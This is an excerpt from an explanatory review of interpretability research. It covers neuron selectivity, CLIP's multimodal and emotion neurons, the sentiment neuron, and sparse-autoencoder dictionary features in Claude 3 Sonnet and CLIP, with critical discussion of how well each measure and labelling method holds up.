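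These experiments show that a network can classify pictures well with very little class selectivity. They don't show that the selective neurons in an ordinary network are unused, because a network trained without such neurons may solve the problem another way. A more informative test of whether a neuron matters for a concept is to ablate the neuron, alone and together with similar neurons, and measure the effect on that concept separately.

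### Automated labelling

Most of these measures start from a named concept, but with millions of dictionary features to examine, researchers often start from the unit and ask a language model to name the concept. The model reads texts that activate the unit and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the unit, and the accuracy of these predictions is the unit's interpretability score. Templeton and colleagues scored 100 random features and 100 random neurons this way, and the features scored clearly higher. They also had a language model rate how well each activating text fitted the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). These ratings measure precision, since they cover only texts that activate the unit.

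The labels are often too broad. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the prompts for their sensitivity test, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature, and they suspect that the descriptions were too general. The interpretability scores are also noisy. When the team examined features with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores by hand, most looked interpretable.

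Interpretability scores barely distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random dictionaries that scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones. Chanin estimates that, on one standard dictionary, two runs must differ by 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful, and the gap here is only about twice that. An automatic label is best treated as a guess about the concept, to be tested for precision and recall on labelled examples.

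### Matching the question to the measure

| Question | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept present when the unit fires? | Precision, at weak as well as strong activations | Cases where the unit stays silent; changes with how common the concept is |
| Does the unit fire whenever the concept is present? | Recall, or sensitivity on newly written texts | False alarms |
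| Is one unit a good detector? | F1; AUC if there is no natural threshold | F1 depends on the negative examples; AUC hides false alarms for rare concepts |
| How few units are enough to read the concept? | F1 or accuracy against *k* | Redundant units; whether the model uses the ones found |
| How evenly do units share an effect? | Effective number; Gini coefficient for lists of equal length | Backups with no effect of their own; noise from many tiny effects |
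| Does the model depend on these units for this concept? | Joint ablation, with other concepts and random units for comparison | Backups outside the chosen set |
| What might an unlabelled unit respond to? | Automated label, then precision and recall | Narrow concepts behind a broad label |

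## The view that some concepts have their own neurons and others are combinations

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI study that found a Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, also found neurons for Australia, Donald Trump, happiness and the colour yellow. But CLIP recognises far more people and emotions than it has neurons of this kind, so the researchers proposed that some concepts have their own neurons and that CLIP represents the rest by combining neurons, often ones for related concepts. For example, the Trump neuron also fires weakly for Mike Pence, Trump's vice-president, and helps to represent Pence.

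### A sentiment neuron in a language model

The idea had a precedent in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on over 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which were favourable. The network read one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updated a memory of 4,096 numbers, and predicted the next byte.

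The team then trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 numbers to separate positive from negative reviews, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. According to OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few of the numbers, and one tracked sentiment almost by itself. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on this neuron gave 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Radford and colleagues also made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by holding the neuron at 1 or −1. The control was imperfect, as one of the negative reviews opens with "Great little item."

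They took the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% as a sign that this one neuron held nearly all the information the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, showed that this doesn't follow. They trained classifiers on all the neurons, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on all the neurons except that one. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent on four sets of reviews.

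| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than a percentage point on three datasets and slightly raised it on the fourth. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most did better than the sentiment neuron on the Stanford data.

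The two sets of results are compatible. One neuron was enough to predict sentiment fairly well, but many others contained overlapping information. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the network while it generated text, so their results don't show that the network could work without it. The best evidence that the network used the neuron is still that changing its value changed the reviews it generated.

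It is less clear why sentiment ended up in one neuron. Radford and colleagues suggested that sentiment is a strong clue to what a reviewer will write next. They also noted that this type of network has gates that act on each neuron's value separately, which may make concepts more likely to line up with single neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network and again found one strongly predictive neuron, this time with the opposite sign, so the result was not a fluke of one training run.

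In later language models, sentiment appears to lie along a direction instead. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a range of models, a single direction has positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Ablating this direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on the Stanford data.

### Neurons in CLIP's last convolutional layer

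Goh and colleagues studied four CLIP models, mainly RN50x4, whose last convolutional layer has about 2,560 neurons. For each neuron, they looked at the pictures that activated it most and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. They also used feature visualisation, which adjusts a picture step by step to raise a neuron's activation. For neurons that respond to several kinds of picture, they added a term that pulls the visualisation towards a chosen theme, so visualisations of the same neuron could show a face in one run and lettering in another.

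They classified a sample of 50 neurons from this layer to estimate how many have a clear meaning. They judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable so far. With only 50 neurons, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is 64% to 88%.

CLIP has neurons for regions, people, religions, brands, holidays, art styles, fictional worlds and much else. Each one responds to a wider variety of pictures than neurons in earlier image networks do. A person detector in Inception v1, an older classifier, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP's yellow neuron responds to the colour and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

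The neurons also fire, more weakly, for associated things. A Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron responds to pictures of breakfast. For this reason, Goh and colleagues preferred not to call them grandmother neurons. They thought of the neurons as something like a visual version of the topics that word embeddings learn, with a person's neuron responding most to that person and less to things that tend to appear in the same context.

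### Emotion neurons

CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". The surprise neuron responds to shocked faces, even when most of the face is hidden, and to "OMG!" and "WTF". Many also respond to body language, animals and drawings. A few are much narrower, such as a neuron for silly expressions that responds mainly to pouting "duckface" selfies and peace signs.

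Some neurons that respond mostly to other things also help represent emotions. For example, a neuron that responds mostly to prisons contributes to "persecuted", and one that responds mostly to question marks contributes to "curious".

Goh and colleagues looked more closely at one neuron in this family, which they called the "mental illness" neuron. It responds to words for negative mental states ("depression", "lonely"), words about treatment ("therapy") and insults ("psycho"), and more weakly to pictures of drugs and of sad or stressed faces.

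To check this description, they divided the neuron's range of activation into equal intervals and collected the same number of pictures from each. This takes millions of pictures, because extreme activations are rare. A labeller then sorted the pictures into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The pictures with the highest activations all fell into categories for negative mental states, while those with the most negative activations showed things like exercise, sport and music events.

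The blind labelling makes this better evidence than a collection of the pictures that activate the neuron most, because the labeller could not fit the categories to the activations. It also shows that what a neuron responds to can change with the strength of its activation. When the team did the same for a neuron that responds to East Africa, strong activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium strength, which is far more common, the neuron responded mostly to the ethnicity of the people shown.

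### Which people and places get a neuron

Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found one in every model. The other people with their own neurons varied from model to model, apparently by chance, although people who appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions were more likely to have one. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues guessed that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

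About 4% of the neurons in RN50x4 respond mainly to a geographic region, or up to 8% by a looser definition. The team estimated this by counting how many of the five words that most activated each neuron were names of places, peoples or currencies. For 64 neurons, all five were. The regions range in size from the northern hemisphere to the west coast of the United States. Many of these neurons also respond to the right part of an unlabeled world map.

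Frequency in the training data doesn't seem to explain which regions have neurons. Every model had an Australia neuron, but not every model had one for the United Kingdom, which is unlikely to be rarer in English text from the internet. Goh and colleagues suggested that a Europe neuron can cover the UK, while Australia, as both a country and a continent, has no obvious larger group. Some models had one neuron for Africa and others had several. These are guesses from four models, but they imply that whether a concept has its own neuron can depend on the training run as well as on how well the model has learned the concept.

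The regional neurons also form a rough hierarchy. The Europe neuron fires for the names of European cities, but the United States neuron generally does not fire for American places that have a more specific neuron, such as one for the west coast. Using the United States neuron to detect pictures of the country would therefore miss many of them.

### Emotions without a neuron

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, yet CLIP can match pictures to the less common words too. To find out how, Goh and colleagues worked backwards from the caption. CLIP scores a picture against a caption with a number called a logit. An attention layer between the last convolutional layer and this score merges the responses from different parts of the picture. If all parts activated the neurons equally, the merging would be linear, and the part of the logit that depends on both picture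 and caption would be

$$\text{logit} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, \mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}$ is the vector for the caption, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. Real pictures are not uniform, and the authors admit that the approximation is "somewhat extreme". Its advantage is that, for any given caption, $W\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}$ is a list of weights with one entry for each image neuron. The caption "I feel jealous" thus defines a linear classifier for jealousy, and the weights show which neurons it relies on.

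An invented example with three neurons shows how this works. Suppose three captions give the following weights.

| Neuron | "jealous" | "bored" | "proud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Grumpy | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Relaxed | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

A picture of a runner-up scowling at someone else's trophy activates the success neuron at 2 and the grumpy neuron at 3. Its score for "jealous", before dividing by the lengths of the vectors, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3. The other two invented pictures show someone scowling on a sofa (grumpy 3, relaxed 2) and a grinning winner (success 3).

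| Picture | "jealous" | "bored" | "proud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowling runner-up | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Scowling on a sofa | 2.1 | 3.3 | −1.5 |
| Grinning winner | 1.8 | 0 | 2.7 |

The model picks the right word each time without a neuron for jealousy, boredom or pride. Ablating the grumpy neuron changes the runner-up picture's scores to 1.2 for "jealous", 0 for "bored" and 1.8 for "proud", so the model now labels it "proud". The same ablation lowers the sofa picture's score for "bored" from 3.3 to 1.2. None of these neurons is specific to jealousy, so ablating a single neuron cannot remove jealousy and leave the other emotions intact.

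The real weight vectors have about 2,560 entries, so Goh and colleagues needed a way to pick out the important ones. They took a list of emotion words from a "feeling wheel", a chart that therapists and psychologists use. They put each word into three prompts, such as "i am feeling jealous" and "a photo of me with a jealous expression on my face", which gave three weight vectors per word. They then trained a sparse linear classifier (logistic regression) to identify the word from the vector. After inspecting the results, they removed neurons that respond to bigrams (adjacent pairs of letters or words).

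| Emotion word | Combination of neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |

Some combinations also include neurons for objects, such as a lightning neuron in "powerful" and a painting neuron in "creative". The mental illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", and "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. Other combinations reflect prejudices in the data. For example, "confident" includes an overweight neuron, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture.

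It is easy to read too much into these combinations. The regression selects the neurons that best distinguish one emotion word from the others, so it can leave out a neuron that matters equally for all of them, such as one for faces. It also returns a short list even when those neurons don't account for most of the score. Because its inputs were captions, it shows which neurons CLIP's text encoder weights for jealousy, but not which ones fire on photographs of jealous people.

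Because the formula is only an approximation, the team checked each published combination on the full model. They ran CLIP on a blank picture, artificially raised the activation of the top neuron, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word rose. This shows that the approximation gives the correct sign for the largest weight. It doesn't test the other neurons in the combination, or whether the model needs any of them for a real photograph. The check also can't show that the effect is specific to one emotion. In the invented example above, raising the grumpy neuron would raise the scores for both "jealous" and "bored".

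Goh and colleagues also looked for structure across all the emotion words using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each weight vector as a sum of a few shared patterns, none with a negative amount. With two patterns, the result roughly matched valence (how pleasant a mood is) and arousal (how intense it is), the two scales psychologists often use to describe mood. With seven, it nearly matched a well-known list of basic emotions: happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry. The exception was "disgusted", which was replaced by a group that included "valued", "loving", "lonely" and "insignificant".

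That result is striking for a model trained only to match pictures with captions, but it may reflect English more than the image neurons. The weight vectors all come from emotion words, which were taken from a feeling wheel that already reflects how psychologists sort emotions. A model trained only on text might produce similar groups.

Combinations also partly explain how CLIP recognises objects. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear classifier for ImageNet on the same neurons and limited it to an average of three neurons per class. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of the pictures. That is poor by modern standards, but random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.5%. The classifier used many of the neurons for whole groups of classes, such as dog breeds or string instruments.

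### Testing the labels

Goh and colleagues chose the neurons they describe because those neurons looked interesting. Their random sample of 50 partly addresses this selection bias, but they judged the sample themselves. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a more independent test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They drew 84 units at random from each of nine image networks, including a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more.

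When the new pictures were also from the extremes, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks, including CLIP, by using pictures from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and accuracy fell sharply. Participants had learned what makes a unit respond most strongly, but this helped them much less in predicting the rest of its behaviour. However, later layers in the CLIP models were clearly easier to interpret than earlier ones, which supports Goh and colleagues' choice of layer. This pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet alone.

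New examples can also show that a neuron's label is wrong. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a "horse racing" neuron in a language model. When researchers wrote new contexts for it, they found that it was a general racing neuron.

The plots of labelled pictures against activation, like the one for the mental illness neuron, have a different weakness. As Goh and colleagues point out, the plots show a neuron's precision but not its recall. Most pictures produce an activation near zero, so a small sample of them is unlikely to include the few about mental illness that the neuron misses. If 900,000 pictures had activations near zero and 900 of them were about mental illness, someone who labelled 50 of the 900,000 would probably see none of the 900, and the plot would show no misses.

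For the Trump neuron, the team partly addressed this. They labelled about 650 pictures by hand and found that more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. They then searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches and measured how strongly each set activated the neuron. This second test can reveal misses because they chose the pictures by subject, not activation. Photographs of Trump activated the neuron most, and those of associates such as Pence and Steve Bannon activated it less. But an image search returns clear, typical photographs, so recall could be lower on more ordinary pictures.

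They also used what they had learned about neurons to predict CLIP's mistakes. One neuron responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". When the team printed "$$$" over 1,000 photographs of other things, CLIP classified 36.4% of them as piggy banks. They found the word "trash" through a neuron that responds to waste containers and also to necklaces. When they printed that word over pictures, CLIP classified 95.4% of them as waste containers. This is a much harder test of the neurons' labels than looking at the pictures that activate each neuron most, because the team had to use the labels to predict behaviour they had not yet seen. It doesn't show that one neuron was responsible, since a printed word affects many neurons.

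### Where neurons and combinations fall short

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied CLIP models whose image encoder is a transformer. They measured how much each neuron contributes to the output through the later attention layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images, so the neurons were selective, but they often contributed to several unrelated concepts. One neuron, for example, contributed to both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car.

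The team tried to describe each neuron's contribution as a sum of text descriptions, and needed 128 per neuron to keep CLIP's classification accuracy close to its original level. That number probably overstates how many concepts a neuron represents, because descriptions overlap and an accurate reconstruction of a long vector takes many terms. Even so, a count this high is hard to reconcile with each neuron having one clear meaning.

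They then used the shared neurons to make CLIP misclassify images. To make it mistake dogs for deer, they looked for words that shared neurons with "deer" and had an image generator make pictures of dogs that included the things those words named. On average, CLIP classified 22.7% of these pictures as deer, compared with 0.3% when they chose the neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, the method succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time, which was still more often than with random neurons.

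Gandelsman and colleagues also note that many neurons in these models encode the same concept, so ablating one of them reveals little. To outline an object in a picture, they averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons most closely related to its class. The neurons in Goh and colleagues' study matched single concepts more neatly. This difference may come from the architecture, the choice of layers, or measuring effects on the output instead of responses to pictures. The transformer results suggest that other CLIP models may not have a neuron for happiness, even though RN50x4 does.

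"Success + grumpy" is itself a direction in activation space, so this view differs from the general idea that concepts are directions only in claiming that each direction involves a few neurons, each with a meaning of its own. Goh and colleagues found single neurons easier to interpret than random directions, but they describe this as a qualitative impression. A stricter test would be to rotate the neuron axes at random before running the sparse regression. If the emotions then needed many more terms, that would show that the short combinations depend on the original neurons.

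Some information in CLIP did not fit this scheme. OpenAI reported that the model could often identify team members' photographs as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. The team looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and the city did not seem to break down into meaningful parts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction or in some more complicated form.

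## The view that each concept has a direction that a dictionary can find

Goh and colleagues could not find a San Francisco neuron, although CLIP often recognises the city. This is less puzzling if most concepts lie along directions that involve many neurons. On this view, superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, but each concept still has its own direction. Because only a few concepts are present in any one input, a sparse autoencoder should be able to recover these directions from the activations alone.

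Templeton and colleagues argue that dictionary learning is the natural method to try if one accepts that concepts are directions in superposition. If it works, features should be easier to interpret than neurons, and changing a feature should change the output in the way its label suggests. Bricken and colleagues had obtained encouraging results in a one-layer model. Some of their features matched clearly defined sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, which made them easy to check. But such a small model represents the world only shallowly, and some features merely predicted likely nouns, for instance after "the" in a text about biology. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial model.

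### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published results for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on text only and counted the "dead" features, those that never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
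| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

They used the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is smaller than the MLP layers and so takes less compute to work with. They also expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. Every earlier layer adds to the residual stream, so a concept that several layers build together can appear there as one direction.

In each of the three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features out of millions were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, may be noise or may contain further concepts. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, though the model can name all of them.

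The team had no list of the model's true concepts to compare against, so they used the training loss as a stand-in for dictionary quality. The loss fell steadily as they used more computing power, and dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable features. They acknowledged that this measure is weak, because nobody knows how much reconstruction error to accept for a given gain in sparsity.

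### Features compared with neurons

Templeton and colleagues tested whether dictionary features merely copy neurons, which would make a dictionary of little use. They took a random subset of features from their smallest dictionary and correlated each with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. When they inspected some of the best matches by hand, they saw almost no resemblance in meaning between feature and neuron.

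A correlation of 0.3 is far higher than two unrelated signals would show over a large sample, so the features are not independent of the neurons. But a correlation no higher than that suggests that each feature draws on many neurons. If a feature were a weighted sum of independent neurons, its squared correlations with them would add up to 1. With none above 0.3² = 0.09, the sum would need at least 12 neurons, compared with two in "success + grumpy". This is only a rough estimate, because real neurons are correlated with one another and a feature's ReLU also lowers the correlations.

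In the automated labelling test described earlier, which used another model, Claude 3 Opus, 100 random features scored higher on average than 100 random neurons. The texts that activated features also fitted their labels more closely. The paper plots these results without stating the averages, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. In a separate manual check of 50 features and 50 neurons, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

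This supports the claim that neurons are a poor place to look for concepts in this model. Showing that the model uses the dictionary's directions would still require experiments that change the activations.

### How the model gets to "sad"

In one of these experiments, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. They then looked for the features that made the model favour "sad" over "happy" as the next word.

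The model gives each possible next token a score, its logit ($\ell$). The team estimated each feature's effect on the difference between the two logits with a quantity called attribution:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\; \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_{\text{sad}} - \ell_{\text{happy}}\right)$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction, and the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ gives how fast the difference changes with each number in the residual stream. Suppose a feature has activation 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient is (0.5, 0.25). Its attribution is 2 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 1, so switching it off should reduce the lead of "sad" over "happy" by about 1.

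This estimate treats the rest of the model as linear, which it isn't. Ablation measures the actual effect by setting the feature to zero at one token position and running the remaining layers. Ablation needs a separate run for every active feature at every position, so researchers often use attribution to choose which features to ablate. In their case studies, Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature and found a correlation of 0.8 between the two measures.

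The same two features ranked highest on both measures. One fires when someone wants or needs time alone, and it was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other fires on sadness, crying and grief, and it was active on "John feels", although the text never states that John is sad. The activations halfway through the model therefore already contained an inference about John's mood. The first feature also contributed to the answer, which suggests that later layers still used what John had said.

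The most active features were a poorer guide than those with the highest attributions to what affected the output. They included one for the "be" in "want to be" and one for the word "alone". The difference was clearer with a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. Someone who lists the most active features on sad text may therefore miss the ones that matter to the output.

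The team described the basketball example as somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the same analysis found mostly features related to the words of the input or output, with no interesting steps in between. The sadness example is also limited because it compares only "sad" and "happy", so a feature that raised "sad" and "angry" equally would have looked just as important as one specific to sadness.

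### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Ablation shows what a model loses without a feature. Researchers can also steer a model by setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

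Ten times the maximum is far outside the feature's normal range, so the result shows that the direction pushes the output towards the bridge, but not that the feature does so at ordinary strengths.

Their work on a feature for errors in code is more convincing, because they tried to prove the label wrong before accepting it. The feature fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program, so it might have been a feature for Python or for typing errors. But it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, and it did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero, where nothing is misspelt, which fits the label "errors in code" but not "typing errors".

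They then steered the model by setting the feature to three times its maximum, and the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they set the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. They had labelled the feature by looking at text where it was active, but the label also predicted the model's behaviour in the first experiment, where the feature had no reason to be active.

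For a few concepts, the team tried a simpler method of finding directions. They took the positive and negative examples they had used to find a feature and subtracted the average activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most did not steer the model as expected. But they used only a handful of examples for each concept and did not claim that the method would fail with more.

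### Text-trained features that respond to images

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts pictures as well as text, but the dictionaries' training data contained no pictures. Many features still responded to pictures of the concepts they responded to in text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on photographs of the bridge, and a feature for backdoors in software fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

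This is good evidence that some of the directions belong to the model and are not just regularities in the dictionary's training text. The dictionary's training did not reward features for firing on photographs, so the model must already have represented the bridge with similar directions in words and in pictures.

It is less clear how common this is, because the team did not report what share of features respond sensibly to images. Some features fired strongly on many pictures regardless of content. To find the bridge feature from a photograph, the team first excluded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift.

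### Weak activations and missed cases

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the strong activations of its feature much better than the weak ones. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's label. The strong activations all matched well, and the match worsened as the activations weakened. For instance, a feature for transport infrastructure responded strongly to trains, tunnels and wormholes, but weakly to instructions about which holes to put parts through.

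They offered several explanations. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. The label might be slightly wrong, or the dictionary might have failed to separate the concept from its neighbours. In any case, they argued, weak activations have little influence on the model, and setting very weak ones to zero hardly increases the reconstruction error.

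That is a reasonable defence of the features as tools for steering, but it is less satisfactory for measuring how widely a concept is spread. If the weak activations of many features partly represent sadness, discarding those activations will make sadness look more concentrated than it is. Weak activations are also usually much more common than strong ones, so a label that fits only the strong ones may be wrong most of the time a feature fires.

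Recall is a bigger gap in the evidence. The team's only direct check of it for the bridge feature used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary on every sentence. The team rightly chose the texts by subject and not by activation, but the test covers only a few sentences, all very clearly about the bridge.

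Tian and colleagues later tested the sensitivity of far more features and found that some interpretable ones often fail to activate on new texts similar to their examples. Even high sensitivity would not guarantee high recall, because the test starts from texts that already activate the feature, and two thirds of these are its strongest examples. A feature for grief after a death, for example, could have perfect sensitivity and still fail to activate on most texts about sadness.

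### A score for features in CLIP

Vision-language models allow a different test, because a computer can compare the pictures that activate a unit without having to describe them in words. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained dictionaries on a large CLIP model whose image encoder is a transformer. Their monosemanticity score is high if the pictures that activate a unit resemble one another. The score includes every picture in the test set, not just the top 20, and gives more weight to pictures that activate the unit more strongly.

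To calculate it, they rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They also run each picture through a separate image model, DINOv2, and take the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ for every pair of pictures *n* and *m*. With $\tilde a_n$ for the rescaled activation on picture *n*, the weighted average is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

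The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. With that formula, any unit that rarely fires would score close to zero, but some of the published scores are 1.00, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

Suppose the test set contains two koalas with a similarity of 0.9 to each other and a bus with a similarity of 0.1 to each koala. A unit with activations of 1 on the koalas and 0.2 on the bus scores (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02) / (1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 0.67. If a unit's activation is 1 on all three, it scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37.

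The next table gives results for Matryoshka dictionaries at the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. Their features are trained in nested groups so that the first group alone can roughly reconstruct the activations and later groups add detail.

| Units | Number of units | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dictionary features | 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
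| Dictionary features | 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Dictionary features | 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Dictionary features | 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The features score much higher than the neurons even when there are equal numbers of both, so the improvement doesn't depend on having a larger dictionary. The best score keeps rising with dictionary size, partly because there are more features to choose from, but the average falls beyond 3,072 features. Stricter sparsity raises the average but reduces how much of the variance the dictionary explains. With one active feature per picture, the average was 0.37 and the dictionary explained 31% of the variance, compared with 0.07 and 75% with 50 active features.

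The comparison with neurons is less fair than it looks. All the neurons in this layer have almost exactly the same score, 0.0135, which is probably just the average similarity of any two pictures in the test set. A neuron that is rarely near its minimum gives nearly every picture a substantial weight after rescaling, so its strongest responses barely affect its score, whereas a sparse feature gives most pictures a weight of zero. The axes of this layer are also arbitrary, as explained earlier for CLIP's shared space, so there was little reason to expect its neurons to have clear meanings. The result is therefore weak evidence about the neurons that Goh and colleagues studied, which came from a convolutional layer with a ReLU.

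The score agrees well with human judgement of how alike a unit's pictures look. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 pictures that most activated each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Over 1,000 pairs, the majority choice matched the score 56% of the time when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and every time when they differed by more than 0.8. But people saw only the pictures with the strongest activations, so the study doesn't show that the score handles weak activations correctly.

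A high score also doesn't show a feature's recall or how many other features share its concept. In the dictionary of 12,288 features, only 20 pairs had mostly the same top 16 pictures, and Pach and colleagues take the lack of overlap as a sign that features focus on different concepts. It might also mean that several features respond to the same concept, such as koalas, but respond most strongly to different pictures of it.

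They also tested whether the features affect behaviour, using LLaVA, a model that passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. They gave it a blank white picture and asked for a love poem. As they raised the value of a pencil feature, the poem's subject shifted from love to pencils. Setting a knife feature to negative values made the model leave the knives out of its description of a photograph.

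A larger experiment went beyond such chosen examples by raising each of 1,000 features in turn while LLaVA described the white picture in one word. The average similarity, in CLIP's shared space, between that word and the pictures that most activated the feature was 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. Randomly paired pictures and class names had a similarity of 0.185, and correct pairs 0.283, so steering closed about two thirds of the gap between the unsteered answers and correct labels. The 1,000 features were the first in a Matryoshka dictionary, which tend to be the more general ones, so narrower features might do worse.

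### Features shared by images and captions

CLIP complicates the idea that each concept has one direction. It is trained to match pictures with captions, but picture and caption vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that most features of an ordinary SAE respond only to pictures or only to text. It also describes "bridges" between the two groups, which are pairs of features that point in similar directions and tend to fire on a picture and its caption. If this is how the model works, a concept such as sadness has at least two directions, one for pictures and one for text.

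Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that the separation is partly a result of how people train dictionaries. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so one needs some further principle to choose between them. They assume that if a concept is truly shared, its feature should have the same average squared activation, or energy, on pictures and on captions:

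$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pictures}}\left[f_k^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}\left[f_k^2\right]$$

A feature that responds only to sad pictures fails this condition because its energy on captions is zero. To encourage features that meet the condition, the team added a small term to the training objective that lowers the loss when a picture and its caption activate the same features to a similar degree. They trained dictionaries with and without this term on six vision-language models, including two versions of CLIP.

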